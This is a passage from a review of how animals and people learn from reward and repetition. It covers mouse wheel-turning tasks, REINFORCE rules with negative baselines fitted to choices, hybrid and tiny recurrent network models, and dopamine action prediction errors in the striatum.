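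*Conformist social learning leads to self-organised prevention against adverse bias* (Toyokawa and Gaissmaier, 2022) describes a case in which a safe option always yields 1 and a risky one yields 1.5 on average, with a standard deviation of 1. Suppose a Q-learner (α = 0.5, β = 4) values both options at 1, tries the risky one and gets 0. The risky option's value falls to 0.5, and the learner now chooses it only 12% of the time. If the risky option had yielded 3 instead, its value would have risen to 2, and the learner would have chosen it 98% of the time, so further tries would soon have corrected the overestimate.

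This learner occasionally returns to the risky option after a bad outcome, but each new bad outcome makes it avoid that option again. In the long run, it prefers the safe option whenever α(β + 1) is above 2, and here it is 2.5. With α at 0.1, it would be 0.5, and the learner would correctly prefer the risky option. Slower learning reduces the bias, but Denrell and March note that it also makes a learner persist longer with options that really are bad.

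A learner can also underestimate an option without avoiding it completely. In *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, Denrell (2024) considers someone who samples an option with a true average of zero. They take two samples, then ten more if the average is positive but only one more if it is negative. An initial average of +1 shrinks to an expected 1/6, while an initial average of −1 shrinks only to −2/3. The bias fades with enough samples. Bayesian learners, which weigh their evidence correctly, are right on average, but most of them still underestimate the option if they sample more after a good first impression.

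In people, the effect of a misleading start may depend on what is at stake. In *The road not taken*, Vanlooy, Harris and colleagues (2026) had volunteers draw balls from two bags with identical contents, after a first round that made one bag look better. The false impression lasted when the volunteers were trying to avoid something unpleasant, but not when they were trying to win money.

A mouse that favours right turns likewise collects little evidence about left ones. But in the hot stove effect, a learner keeps a mistaken value because it avoids the option, and enough further samples would correct the error. The one-sided mice eventually made plenty of left turns, and many reversed their original bias, yet they still relied on the patch that the bias had led them to learn about first.

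### What averages hide

These differences between mice are easy to lose by averaging. Imagine one mouse that uses only the right patch and another that uses only the left, each following its strategy 90% of the time. The table shows how often each turns right:

| | Patch on the left | Blank screen | Patch on the right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses only the right patch | 10% | 10% | 90% |
| Uses only the left patch | 10% | 90% | 90% |
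| Average of these two | 10% | 50% | 90% |
| Uses both patches | 10% | 50% | 90% |

The two animals' average looks exactly like the results of a balanced mouse, although neither animal is balanced. Averaging can also make sudden jumps on different days look like gradual improvement.

Researchers who work with artificial agents usually train the same program several times from different random starts, then report the average or best run. In *From Optimal Policies to Individual Differences*, Govoni, Bartashevich and colleagues (2026) object that this treats the variation between runs as noise, when it may be what a biologist wants to explain. Chance events early in training can push an agent towards one strategy, and the agent's own choices then reinforce that strategy. Deep reinforcement-learning agents can also give too much weight to their earliest experience.

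Some engineers get varied agents by rewarding novelty directly. Govoni and colleagues would rather see differences arise from each agent's own experience, as they think happens in animals, but they doubt that random choices alone can produce differences as wide and consistent as those between animals. They leave open when a temporary difference becomes permanent. In Liebana and colleagues' network, a difference can last once the agent earns nearly all the available reward, because little error remains to push it towards a different strategy.

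## Learning rules recovered from animals' choices

Liebana and colleagues started with a learning rule, gradient training in a small network, and checked whether simulations that followed it behaved like their mice. Jonathan Pillow and colleagues at Princeton University instead start with the choices of animals learning a task from scratch (*de novo* learning) and search for the rule that best predicts how those choices change. The best rules they found for mice's learning resemble REINFORCE, but with a baseline that an engineer would be unlikely to choose.

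### Turning choices into weights

Most of this work uses the International Brain Laboratory's task, in which a mouse turns a wheel to centre a striped patch. The method describes the mouse's policy on each trial with a few weights. The simplest version has two:

log odds of turning right = (stimulus weight × s) + bias weight

Here s is the contrast of the patch, positive on the right and negative on the left. Suppose the bias weight is 0.5. With a stimulus weight of 0, the mouse turns right 62% of the time, whatever is on the screen. With a stimulus weight of 3, it turns right 97% of the time for a full-contrast patch on the right and 8% of the time for one on the left.

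After each trial, the weights change through learning and, in most versions, random noise. A candidate rule determines the learned change based on what the mouse saw, what it did and whether it got water. The researchers adjust the rule's settings to maximize the probability of the mouse's actual sequence of choices.

Nobody can observe the weights, and a single choice gives very little information about them. If a mouse is equally likely to choose either option, a change of 0.015 in the log odds shifts the probability of its next choice by only 0.4 percentage points. The method can therefore detect only patterns that recur over thousands of trials.

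### From 30% to 92%

Ashwood, Roy and colleagues (2020), in *Inferring learning rules from animal decision-making*, applied the method to 13 mice, using 6,000 trials from each as it went from chance to more than 70% correct. They began with plain REINFORCE, which has no baseline and for this task becomes

change in weight = α r (y − p) x

The reward r is 1 or 0, y is 1 for a right turn and 0 for a left turn, and p is the probability the policy assigned to a right turn. The input x is the signed contrast s for the stimulus weight and always 1 for the bias weight.

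On average, this rule accounted for 30% of the changes in the mice's policies when both weights shared one learning rate, and 92% when each weight had its own learning rate and baseline.

These percentages are easy to misread. For each trial, the researchers calculated what share of the squared estimated change in the two weights lay along the direction in which the rule would move them. This share would average 50% if every direction were equally likely, and a simulated mouse that followed REINFORCE, with added noise, scored only 53%. The estimated changes also depend on the rule, because the method uses the rule's predictions to estimate the weights. A more flexible rule can therefore shift the estimates towards its own predictions.

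Ashwood and colleagues also compared the rules using a score that penalises extra parameters. The version with baselines was the best fit for more mice than any other rule, although which rule fitted best varied considerably between animals. Baselines also helped explain learning in 19 rats that heard two tones and had to report which was louder.

In every mouse, the bias weight had a higher learning rate than the stimulus weight. Ashwood and colleagues point out that such a mouse does not adjust its weights in the direction that increases reward fastest. It should still improve on average, because as long as both learning rates are positive, the adjustments still go in a direction that increases expected reward.

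The baselines are stranger, since many were below 0 or above 1. A baseline below 0, as in the lever example, strengthens even an unrewarded choice. One above 1 weakens every choice, including rewarded ones, so the animal tends to switch.

In a review published with the paper, a NeurIPS reviewer asked whether the negative result might be an artefact of REINFORCE. Later work has only partly answered this question.

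### A negative baseline in numbers

Suppose that a full-contrast patch appears on the right. The mouse has a 50% chance of turning either way, turns left and gets nothing. With a baseline b, the rule becomes

change in weight = α (r − b)(y − p) x

The learning rate is 0.1, r and y are both 0, p is 0.5 and x is 1. With a baseline of +0.5, the stimulus weight rises by 0.025, so the mouse becomes more likely to turn right for the next patch on the right. With a baseline of 0, the weight does not change. With a baseline of −0.3, the weight falls by 0.015, so the mouse becomes slightly more likely to repeat its mistake.

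One can see why by splitting the rule in two. If b is −0.3, then r − b is r + 0.3, and

change in weight = α r (y − p) x + 0.3 α (y − p) x

The first term is plain REINFORCE. The second term contains no reward and strengthens whatever action the mouse took. Its size depends on the *action prediction error*, y − p, which is the difference between the action taken and how strongly the policy predicted it.

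| What the mouse does | Change from reward | Change from repetition | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turns left, gets nothing | 0 | −0.015 | −0.015 |
| Turns right, gets water | +0.050 | +0.015 | +0.065 |

This is why an agent with a negative baseline appears to obey both of Thorndike's laws. The same equation describes a standard agent with this unusual setting and an agent that learns separately from reward and from repetition. Fitting cannot distinguish the two descriptions, because they make identical predictions about every choice.

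The repetition term acts on the bias weight much like an action kernel. Suppose the bias weight starts at 0 with a learning rate of 1, and the mouse turns left five times on blank screens without reward. Plain REINFORCE would leave the mouse's chance of turning left at 50%, but a baseline of −0.3 would raise it to 66%. In the stimulus weight, repetition strengthens the link between a patch and a turn, which is closer to Thorndike's own wording of the law of exercise.

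As a mouse becomes more skilled, each error sets back its learning more. A mouse with a stimulus weight of 2 and no bias responds correctly to a full-contrast patch 88% of the time. A correct turn then raises the weight by about 0.016, while an error lowers it by about 0.026, because the wrong turn was the less likely action. An error therefore undoes the learning from about 1.6 correct trials, which could look like forgetting to an observer.

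The mouse still learns, because the baseline does not affect the average change, which is +0.025 in the 50:50 example. However, a negative baseline makes the individual steps more erratic. With a baseline of −0.3, they lie 0.04 above or below the average, compared with 0.025 for a baseline of 0 and no deviation for +0.5. The negative baseline is suboptimal compared with a learner that takes steadier steps, but much of the difference could disappear if the learning rate were low.

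### Fitting each mouse separately

Geadah and Pillow (2025), in *Inferring learning rules during de novo task learning*, fitted a richer version separately to each of 31 mice. The mice had trained for a median of 22 days and 12,708 trials. The policy had five weights, for bias, a patch on the left, a patch on the right, the previous choice and the previous correct side. Each weight had its own learning rate, baseline, noise and decay rate. The researchers selected mice that had reached the level required for the next stage of training, so the fitted rules describe successful learners.

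The baselines were again negative across the group. Individual mice also learned about one side faster than the other, but the group as a whole favoured neither side. This fits the one-sided strategies that Liebana and colleagues traced to early biases.

The model included weight decay as an alternative to the negative baseline for explaining forgetting. If the weights shrank towards zero after every trial, a mouse would lose some of its skill whether or not it had just made an error. Removing decay did not significantly worsen the fit, so the baseline was enough to account for most of the apparent forgetting.

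Geadah and Pillow also looked for a sign of the negative baseline in the raw choices, and found that mice earned less than their average reward on the trial after an error. If that average covers all of training, this is weaker support than it seems, because improvement over training can produce the same result. A mouse that gets 50% of trials right in the first half of training and 90% in the second averages 70% overall. Five out of six of its errors come from the first half, so even if no trial affects the next, it gets only about 57% right on trials that follow an error. Periods of disengagement, which Fritsche and colleagues found in their mice, would add to the difference.

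The study also compared policy gradient with value learning, which partly answers the reviewer. Policy gradient predicted the choices better than a value learner taken from Lak and colleagues, but that value learner was a poor model of learning from scratch. It kept one value for turning left and one for turning right, and these values shifted only the point at which the mouse switched from one turn to the other. The noise in its perception set how steeply its choices followed the patch. A mouse that begins by ignoring the patch needs to change that steepness. The result therefore provides little evidence about value learners that can form new links, such as the network that Liebana and colleagues used.

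In a further version of the model, the learning rate could drift. It fluctuated and then rose in mice given the laboratory's usual training, which introduces faint patches gradually. It fell sharply in a second group, which saw every contrast from the start. Geadah and Pillow suggest that the mice may have been responding to how changeable the task seemed, or that their engagement varied. In plain REINFORCE, the learning rate multiplies the reward, so a mouse that learns faster is indistinguishable from one that has come to value its water more.

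### Letting a network find the rule

Both of those studies fitted learning rules written by hand. Liu and colleagues replaced the handwritten rule with an artificial neural network. The network takes in the current weights, the patch, the choice and the reward, and outputs the change in the weights. The policy is still the simple two-weight formula, so a researcher can read off what the mouse has learned. Liu and colleagues suggest that departures from standard reinforcement learning could inform the design of AI.

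This network's update is memoryless. Another version first passes the same information through a recurrent network, which keeps an internal state from one trial to the next, so the size of a learning step can depend on events many trials earlier.

The researchers tested both versions of the network on simulated mice with known learning rules. For mice that followed plain REINFORCE, the memoryless network recovered the rule, including the absence of learning after errors. Other simulated mice followed a rule in which each reward also gave credit to choices from earlier trials, so learning steps were larger after a run of successes. Only the network with memory recovered this pattern.

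For real mice, Liu and colleagues used data that Ashwood and colleagues had prepared, taking the first 10,000 trials from each of 12 animals. They fitted the rule to some of the mice and tested it on the others. Their score was the *log-likelihood*, the sum over all trials of the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the mouse's actual choice. Scores closer to zero are better. From the totals one can work out the typical probability per choice, using a geometric mean:

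| Rule | Log-likelihood on held-out mice | Typical probability given to the actual choice |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing at 50:50 | −83,178 | 50.0% |
| REINFORCE, baseline not allowed below 0 | −68,532 | 56.5% |
| REINFORCE, any baseline | −60,576 | 60.4% |
| Memoryless network | −60,360 | 60.5% |
| Network with memory | −59,892 | 60.7% |

Full freedom to choose the rule, including memory, improved the score by 684, or about 1%. The improvement was statistically reliable and also appeared when the researchers predicted later trials from earlier ones. Forbidding a negative baseline worsened the score by 7,956, nearly twelve times as much. So the largest departure this study measured is in the baseline, a single setting of REINFORCE, and the two networks add refinements to it.

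### Larger steps after a run of rewards

The network with memory took larger learning steps after a run of rewarded trials than after a run of unrewarded ones. The difference grew as the run lengthened from one trial to four. Rewards received 27 to 30 trials earlier still had a detectable but weaker effect.

Adding the previous trial to the memoryless model's policy brought its score to −60,168, which closed only about two fifths of the gap to the recurrent network. The recurrent network also outperformed a memoryless network with as many parameters. Both results suggest that longer memory itself helps predict the mice's choices.

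It is less clear what the memory represents. Fast learners collect more rewards, so in a model fitted to a group of fast and slow learners, the fast learners' larger steps might look like an effect of their recent successes. Liu and colleagues simulated such a group and did not consistently find the pattern, which makes this explanation less likely.

A more serious alternative explanation is that each mouse's learning rate changes over time. Geadah and Pillow found that the average learning rate rose with accuracy during standard training, with a correlation of 0.92. If mice learn faster in periods when they are also getting more rewards, a network limited to one fixed rule will show larger steps after runs of rewards. Liu and colleagues compared the steps at the same stimulus weight, which partly controls for the stage of training, and fitting separate networks to the two halves of training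 did not improve the predictions. But neither check rules out short-term changes in attention. A mouse that is attentive for fifty trials and then loses interest would earn more rewards while attentive, and attention might be what makes the steps larger.

If reward history sets the step size directly, giving a mouse a few easy trials should make it learn more from the next hard one. If attention sets the step size, easy trials would help only by keeping the mouse interested. The existing data only show which trials happened to go well, but an experimenter could insert easy trials at random and measure their effect.

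### Repetition, forgetting or drift

Liu and colleagues leave open whether the negative baseline comes from perseveration, forgetting or a mismatch between their model and the mice. The decay test provides some evidence against simple forgetting. Perseveration fits well because the repetition term closely resembles an action kernel.

A negative baseline could improve the predictions even if the mouse learned nothing from its errors. When the method predicts a held-out mouse, it updates the weights with the mouse's real choices. Vloeberghs and colleagues raised the possibility that a mouse's side preference drifts at random. If it drifts to the left, the mouse makes a series of left turns, many of them wrong. A model with a negative baseline follows the drift, because every left turn moves its bias weight to the left. A model with a positive baseline moves the weight to the right after each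 wrong left turn.

The models of Ashwood and colleagues and of Geadah and Pillow include random noise in the weights, which can account for some of this drift. Their baselines were still negative, which is some evidence that the effect is real. The networks of Liu and colleagues have no noise term, so drift could affect them more. Liu and colleagues found that adding noise to the simulated weights made the recovered rule less accurate, but each of their simulated mice had a fixed side bias. A simulation with a drifting bias and no learning from errors would show how negative a baseline the method estimates when the true one is zero.

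Accuracy on the next trial, measured separately for left and right patches, could also help to distinguish the accounts. After a mouse wrongly turns left for a patch on the right, an action kernel makes further left turns more likely, so the mouse becomes less accurate if the next patch is on the right and more accurate if it is on the left. A weakened stimulus weight makes it less accurate on both sides, at least in the version with a single weight for both patches. The test of reward after errors hides this difference because it averages over the next trial's stimulus.

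The approach has other limits. The three studies share a senior author and draw mainly on one mouse task, so they are far from independent. Liu and colleagues pooled their mice because fitting a network takes a lot of data, but in their simulations, pooling fast and slow learners produced an intermediate rule that no animal followed. Repeated fits from different random starts produced somewhat different rules that predicted choices about equally well, although every fit showed the negative baseline and the dependence on reward history. The method also assumes that the simple formula for choices is correct. When simulated mice combined their evidence in a way the formula could not express, the error in the recovered rule rose by about 60%.

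### Flexible models of a familiar kind of task

Researchers have used flexible models more often in tasks that require no new skill, where the learner only has to track which option is currently most rewarding. In one of the largest studies, flexible models outperformed standard ones by much more than 1%.

In *Hybrid neural–cognitive models reveal how memory shapes human reward learning* (Eckstein, Summerfield and colleagues, 2026), 862 people chose repeatedly among four options. Each choice earned between 1 and 100 points, and each option's average reward drifted over time. The researchers compared many versions of Q-learning, and the best one included forgetting and a tendency to repeat the last choice. It predicted 60.6% of choices by people it had not been fitted to, compared with 25% for guessing. A general recurrent network predicted 68.3%.

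To find out what the network had that Q-learning lacked, they built three hybrids, each less restricted than the one before:

| Model | What it can use | Choices predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Best Q-learning | Fixed formulas for updating values and repeating choices | 60.6% |
| Flexible formulas | The same information, with any formula | 60.8% |
| Added context | Current values and repetition tendencies of all four options | 65.4% |
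| Added memory | A separate, flexible memory of past rewards and another of past actions | 68.3% |
| General recurrent network | Everything, combined in any way | 68.3% |

Replacing the fixed update formula with a learned one made almost no difference. The network in the first hybrid could have learned any way of combining the old value with the new reward, but it learned something close to the ordinary Q-learning update. The limitation was that Q-learning keeps only one number per option for the rewards, and that number must both summarise the past and drive the next choice.

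The successful hybrid separated these jobs. Its memory affected choices only by changing how the model turned the latest reward into a value, so 60 points could produce a high value after one history and a low value after another. Parts of the memory tracked the last few rewards, while others tracked the whole history and so recorded how rewarding the task had been overall. The model did not calculate a reward prediction error.

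A running average of rewards fails to explain one pattern in people's choices. Suppose an option pays 40 points and then 60 on one occasion, and 80 and then 60 on another. A Q-learner with a learning rate of 0.5 and a starting value of 50 values the option at 52.5 after the rise and 62.5 after the fall, so it is more likely to stay with the option after the fall. People were more likely to stay after the rise, as if they expected the improvement to continue. They also repeated one option for long stretches and sometimes tried all four in turn. Only the hybrid with memory came close to reproducing these sequences.

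The best hybrid still learned from rewards and from actions separately, then added the two outputs. Eckstein and colleagues trace this division to Thorndike's two laws. Giving both parts access to everything, as the general network did, brought no improvement. Kevin Miller, who worked on the wheel-turning mice and the planning rats, is also an author here, but the data in this study could have contradicted the division and did not.

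Some of the gap between 60.6% and 68.3% may have simpler causes. In the best Q-learning model, the tendency to repeat a choice depended only on the last trial, whereas in the hybrid with context it could build up over several trials. In the debate over positivity bias, that difference in the kernel changed a study's conclusion. Eckstein and colleagues also fitted one model to all participants, and a network with memory can use a person's first few dozen choices to adapt its predictions to that person's tendencies. The researchers' further analyses indicate that this adaptation does not explain their main results, but they accept that it may have contributed.

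### Networks small enough to read

A large network may predict choices well without anyone understanding how. Ji-An, Benna and Mattar (2025), in *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks*, therefore used networks with as few as one to four units. They fitted these to the choices of individual monkeys, rats, mice and people in six reward-learning tasks, and compared them with more than 30 classical models in the animal tasks and more than ten in the human ones. The tiny networks usually predicted choices better than classical models with the same number of variables that change from trial to trial.

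One or two units were enough to predict the choices of most animals in the simpler two-choice tasks. Adding more did not help, and sometimes made the predictions worse because there was too little data to fit the extra units. Predicting people's choices took 5 to 20 units, probably because their tasks had more options and, in one case, graded rewards. A task with two options and all-or-nothing rewards gives an animal little opportunity to reveal any complicated memory it has, which helps to reconcile the tiny networks with the rich memory that Eckstein and colleagues found.

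If a model has a single unit, researchers can plot how each outcome changes the animal's preference, depending on the current preference. For one monkey, the plot showed perseveration only when the monkey already strongly preferred an option. An ordinary action kernel adds the same amount whatever the animal's preference, so without the plot, researchers would have had to think of this pattern before they could test for it.

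A two-unit network also revealed that when a choice went unrewarded, the same monkey's value for it drifted towards the value of the *other* option, rather than towards zero as in standard Q-learning. Suppose the two values are 0.8 and 0.4. As failures accumulate on the better option, a Q-learner's value for it eventually drops below 0.4, and the learner comes to prefer the alternative. With the monkey's rule, the value approaches 0.4 and stops there, so failure alone leads to indifference. When Ji-An and colleagues added this drift to a Q-learner, it predicted the monkey's choices nearly as well as the network did, so the gain over standard Q-learning came from one understandable change to the rule.

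Because the tiny networks are more flexible than the classical models, they need more data. They needed between 500 and 3,000 trials from an individual before they outperformed the classical models. The researchers reduced this to 350 for one mouse by first training a large network on all the animals, then training a tiny one to reproduce the large network's predictions for that mouse.

A network of this kind that succeeds in a familiar task may not succeed in a new one. Liu and colleagues used a small network with eight units to predict their mice's choices directly. It scored −60,564, almost the same as REINFORCE with a free baseline. Such a network has to infer both what the mouse is learning and how its choices follow from that. Their own method uses a simple formula for the choices, so the network only has to find the learning rule.

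### Learning from reward without a value learner

All of these models keep something like a value or a policy that reward adjusts. Collins (2025), in *A habit and working memory model as an alternative account*, argues that people may not need one, at least in some tasks. Collins reanalysed seven datasets, covering 594 people, from tasks in which the right action depends on what the person sees. The best explanation of their choices combined working memory, which holds a small amount of recent information and learns quickly, with a slower process that forms habit-like associations. According to Collins, neither process can be interpreted as a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm.

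Such a pair can learn from reward even though the habit doesn't register it, because the habit copies choices guided by a memory that does. Suppose someone has to find out which of three keys goes with a picture. They try the second key, it works, and they remember this for the next few trials. Each time the picture returns, they press the second key again, and each press strengthens the habit. By the time other pictures have pushed the answer out of memory, the habit can supply it.

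A researcher who fitted only a value-learning model to this person's choices would see rewarded actions become steadily more likely, and would probably conclude that the person had learned the actions' values. Collins warns that the effects of memory and repetition are easily mistaken for reinforcement learning. The same mistake can occur when a policy-gradient rule absorbs repetition into its baseline.

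Other theorists have generalized the habit half of this account. *Understanding dual process cognition via the minimum description length principle* describes a group of recent models that replace the usual value-based account of habit with learning from practice alone. In these models, the learning target is the action the agent took, and the same mechanism explains both long-established habits and the tendency to repeat a choice from one trial to the next. The repetition term implicit in a negative baseline has the same target.

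The two accounts differ over what reward does. In the mouse models, reward and repetition both change the same weights, and a rewarded turn has the larger effect. In a pure practice model, reward affects a habit only by influencing which action the animal takes. Comparing them would require making an animal perform an action equally often with and without reward, then seeing which version it repeats more. Free choices during training cannot provide this comparison, because animals soon perform the rewarded action more often.

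## Brain recordings and interventions: is repetition learned apart from reward?

Choices alone cannot show whether repetition has its own learning signal, because a policy gradient with a negative baseline would produce the same choices. Brain recordings might, because the signal that strengthens a repeated action should change with the reward if repetition is a by-product of reward learning. If repetition is a separate process, there may be a signal that strengthens repeated actions regardless of reward, and an experimenter could add or remove that signal to test its effect on repetition.

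### Two prediction errors

The action prediction error has the same form as the reward prediction error, with the action taken in place of the reward received. Each can drive its own learning rule:

V ← V + α(r − V)

A ← A + α(a − A)

V is the reward a mouse expects after a particular sound, and r is the reward it gets. A is how strongly that sound predicts a left turn, from 0 to 1, and a is 1 if the mouse turns left and 0 if it doesn't. The second rule is the same action kernel as before, but specific to one sound.

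Suppose a trained mouse expects 0.9 of a drop of water after a familiar sound, and the sound predicts a left turn with a strength of 0.9. After an unfamiliar sound, both numbers are 0.5.

| What happens | Reward prediction error | Action prediction error |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar sound, left turn, one drop | +0.1 | +0.1 |
| Familiar sound, left turn, no water | −0.9 | +0.1 |
| Familiar sound, left turn, three drops | +2.1 | +0.1 |
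| Unfamiliar sound, left turn, one drop | +0.5 | +0.5 |

Only the two middle rows separate the errors, so an experimenter has to change the reward to tell them apart.

An animal that had only the action prediction error could not learn a rewarded task. Suppose it turns left with probability A. Each left turn raises A by α(1 − A), where α is the learning rate, and each right turn lowers A by αA. The average change per trial is therefore αA(1 − A) − α(1 − A)A, which is zero. A may drift up or down by chance, but the water does not influence the direction.

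If a reward learner already makes the mouse turn left 80% of the time after this sound, A moves toward 0.8. A then favors the left turn even when no water comes. With α = 0.1, ten unrewarded left turns in a row reduce V from 0.9 to 0.31, while A rises from 0.9 to 0.97. This persistence helps the mouse if the missing water was bad luck, but hurts it if the reward has moved.

### A dopamine signal that follows movement

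Kevin Miller and other theorists of habit had predicted that some dopamine neurons would signal the second error. Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues looked for this signal in mice that were learning to sort sounds (*Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*, 2025). A mouse poked its nose into a central port and heard half a second of overlapping tones. Water was available at one side port if most of the tones were high, and at the other if most were low.

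The researchers measured dopamine in two parts of the striatum with a fluorescent sensor. In the ventral striatum, dopamine rose when water arrived and dipped when it didn't, like a reward prediction error. In the tail of the striatum, at the back, dopamine hardly responded to water but rose when the mouse turned away from the recorded side of its brain, both in the task and while it explored an open arena.

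The tail signal shrank over training, and the number of trials a mouse had done accounted for more of the change than the speed and angle of its turns. A signal that merely accompanied movement would stay the same as long as the movements did. The signal was also smaller if the mouse had just made the same turn for the same sound. In six trained mice, the researchers then replaced one familiar sound with white noise, so the mice had to make a familiar turn after an unfamiliar sound. Dopamine in the tail rose more during the turn than it had before the change. The white noise gave the mice less reason to expect water, and the ventral striatum responded less to it than to the sound it replaced.

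To separate the two errors, the researchers sometimes tripled the drop of water or withheld it (the middle rows of the table). This changed the ventral signal but not, to a significant degree, the tail signal.

The recordings call for some caution. The researchers excluded eight mice from the tail group because their dopamine responded to reward, which other laboratories had not seen in the tail. They checked the recording fibre's position in six of the eight, and it was outside the tail in all six. The exclusion therefore looks reasonable, but it makes the lack of reward responses in the remaining mice weaker evidence that dopamine in the tail does not respond to reward. Task events also explained only 5.5% of the variation in the tail signal over a whole session, compared with 31% in the ventral striatum.

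One control result fits the theory poorly. On some trials the researchers played no sound, and the tail signal during the turn did not differ significantly from usual. They took this as evidence that the signal does not come from sound. But silence, like white noise, should poorly predict which way a trained mouse will turn, so an action prediction error should have been larger than usual.

### Adding and removing the signal

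Recordings can show that dopamine accompanies unexpected actions, but not that it causes learning. To test this, Greenstreet and colleagues used light to release extra dopamine in the tail of the striatum on one side of the brain. They did so while the mouse was at the central port, on trials when the sound signalled a turn to the opposite side. Over the session, the mice came to favour that turn. The light did not bias the choice on the trial when it came on, so the extra dopamine seems to have changed what the mice learned without directly causing the movement.

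The extra dopamine did not act like a reward. Mice did not prefer a place where they received it, and it had no effect when it came with the outcome of a choice. It also had no effect when the mice chose freely between ports, which suggests that it strengthens a turn only in connection with a particular sound. Stimulating the ventral striatum did bias free choices. But ventral stimulation at the time of the outcome made no difference in the sound task, which is puzzling because a larger reward prediction error should have strengthened the choice.

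Stimulation shows what added dopamine can do, but naturally released dopamine may act differently. Four trained mice were more likely to repeat a choice on the next trial when the natural dopamine response in the tail of the striatum had been larger. The analysis controlled for the difficulty of the current sound but not the previous one. A hard sound predicts the turn less well, so it should produce a larger action prediction error, and Lak and colleagues found that animals tend to repeat choices that were rewarded on hard trials. The previous sound's difficulty could therefore explain both the larger response and the repetition. If it did, reward responses in the ventral striatum would be expected to show a similar correlation, but they did not.

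Destroying the tail, or only its dopamine supply, before training made mice learn more slowly and reach a lower accuracy. These mice might have learned normally but been unable to use what they had learned. To check this, the researchers infused the tail with a drug that blocks a receptor involved in changing the connections between neurons. The drug impaired learning but did not affect mice that already knew the task, so the tail seems to contribute to learning itself.

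The timing fits the idea that reward learning comes first. Briefly silencing either of two types of neuron in the tail of the striatum made little difference early in training, and the effects became consistent only once the mice were choosing correctly more than 65% of the time. In simulations, an agent with only the action error kept choosing at random, one with only the reward error learned the task, and one with both learned it faster.

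Trained mice rely heavily on the tail of the striatum, since inactivating it impairs their choices. To reproduce this shift toward the tail, Greenstreet and colleagues had to assume that the reward system's own links between sounds and turns fade once rewards stop being surprising. The dopamine experiments do not test that assumption. The researchers do cite work on the monkey equivalent of the tail, where learned links lasted more than 100 days without reward.

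### Other readings of the tail signal

Tail dopamine could signal something other than an unexpected action. Greenstreet and colleagues found no significant response when they played the task's tones or the white noise to mice outside the task, which counts against a simple response to sound. Releasing dopamine in a motionless mouse did not make the mouse more likely to move, although some researchers think that movement-related dopamine starts or strengthens movements. The team also simulated signals for movement alone, novelty and salience, which they modelled as a mixture of value and novelty. None matched the recordings in every condition, but the simulations were meant to predict only the direction of each change, not its size.

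Threat is a harder case, because other laboratories had found that air puffs and loud noises trigger dopamine release in the tail of the striatum, and had proposed that this dopamine signals errors in predicting threats. Zafiri, Salinas-Hernández and colleagues (2025) found in *Dopamine prediction error signaling in a unique nigrostriatal circuit* that male mice need this dopamine to learn that a cue predicts danger, but not to learn that it predicts reward. Green, Iyer and colleagues (2026) found in *Dopamine in the ventral and tail of striatum* that, in foraging mice, dopamine in the tail reflected how close the animal was to a "monster object" and which way the animal was facing.

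The finding about reward cues is compatible with the result of the sound task, in which mice had to link a sound with a turn as well as with water. Greenstreet and colleagues also saw threat responses in their mice, although they detected no aversive effect from stimulating dopamine in the tail of the striatum. They suggest that separate groups of dopamine neurons may produce the two signals.

A full prediction error should also be able to go negative. Dopamine neurons that signal reward, for example, fire less when an expected reward doesn't arrive. In The Transmitter's *Some dopamine neurons signal default behaviors to reinforce habits*, the neuroscientist Nathaniel Daw says the evidence would be more conclusive if tail dopamine fell when a mouse withheld a predicted action. Greenstreet and colleagues never saw a dip at the time of action, and their model of the signal sets negative values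 to zero. Marcus Stephenson-Jones, one of the study's leaders, replies that withholding a movement often involves tensing muscles, which might produce its own positive error. His explanation may be true, but it makes the theory harder to refute.

*Striatum-wide dopamine encodes trajectory errors separated from value* offers another interpretation of movement-related dopamine. In that study, mice's dopamine response to a cue reflected how their speed and direction compared with the best route to a goal. Such a signal might also shrink with practice if the animal's movements became more direct.

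Greenstreet and colleagues suggest that movement-related dopamine throughout the striatum may be an action prediction error. The evidence from other regions is mixed. Lee, Mattar and colleagues (2019), in *Reward prediction error does not explain movement selectivity in DMS-projecting dopamine neurons*, found that a reward prediction error for particular actions could not account for movement signals in the dorsomedial striatum of mice. This is consistent with an action prediction error but does not demonstrate one. But Tsutsui-Kimura, Matsumoto and colleagues (2020), in *Distinct temporal difference error signals in dopamine axons*, found that dopamine activity during another choice task was similar in the ventral, dorsomedial and dorsolateral striatum and reflected value, confidence and reward. In Liebana and colleagues' mice, dorsolateral dopamine also followed a kind of reward prediction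 error.

A dopamine signal that is independent of reward need not concern actions. Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025) found in *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains* that dopamine in two striatal regions of rats also reflected errors in predicting neutral cues. Even the standard account, in which dopamine signals reward prediction errors, is in dispute. In their review *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors*, Dudhabhate and Costa (2026) expect researchers either to improve that account substantially or to abandon it.

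### Past choices in the frontal cortex

The tail experiments concern links between a sound and a turn, but Lebedeva and colleagues' mice repeated their turns even though the tone didn't indicate which way to turn. The researchers recorded nearly 20,000 units, each roughly one neuron, in the frontal cortex and several other regions. They focused on the fifth of a second before the tone, when the mouse had to hold the wheel still.

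Activity at that moment predicted the coming turn only in the anterior secondary motor cortex. This activity also tracked P, the running average of past choices in the behavioural model, even among trials with the same upcoming turn. For example, one neuron was almost silent after a long run of right turns but active after a run of left turns, even if the next turn was to the right.

Such correlations can easily arise by accident. If an electrode shifts slowly and a neuron's recorded activity falls during a session that began with a left block, the neuron will seem to prefer left turns. To guard against this, the researchers compared each session's neural activity with the choices from other sessions, and the link with P remained. They found no reliable link with R, the average based on reward. But P was much larger than R in these mice, so activity reflecting their sum would look much like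 activity reflecting P alone.

The researchers then used light to silence this region during the choice on a random fifth of trials. As mentioned earlier, this reduced repetition, accuracy and the influence of past rewards. It also increased the six mice's median response time from 1.9 to 2.6 seconds. Silencing the medial prefrontal cortex, which lies just below, had no significant effect at that point in the trial. The experiment therefore shows that mice need the motor region to act on either past choices or past rewards, but it doesn't show that the region serves only repetition.

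The mouse's behavior on the trial after silencing is better evidence for separate learning. A choice made during silencing had less influence than usual on the next choice, while the combination of choice and reward had more. If both effects depended on one learning signal, we would expect both to weaken. But a drifting side preference could explain part of the result. Silencing made the choice more random, so it would resemble the next one less even if the mouse learned nothing from its own actions.

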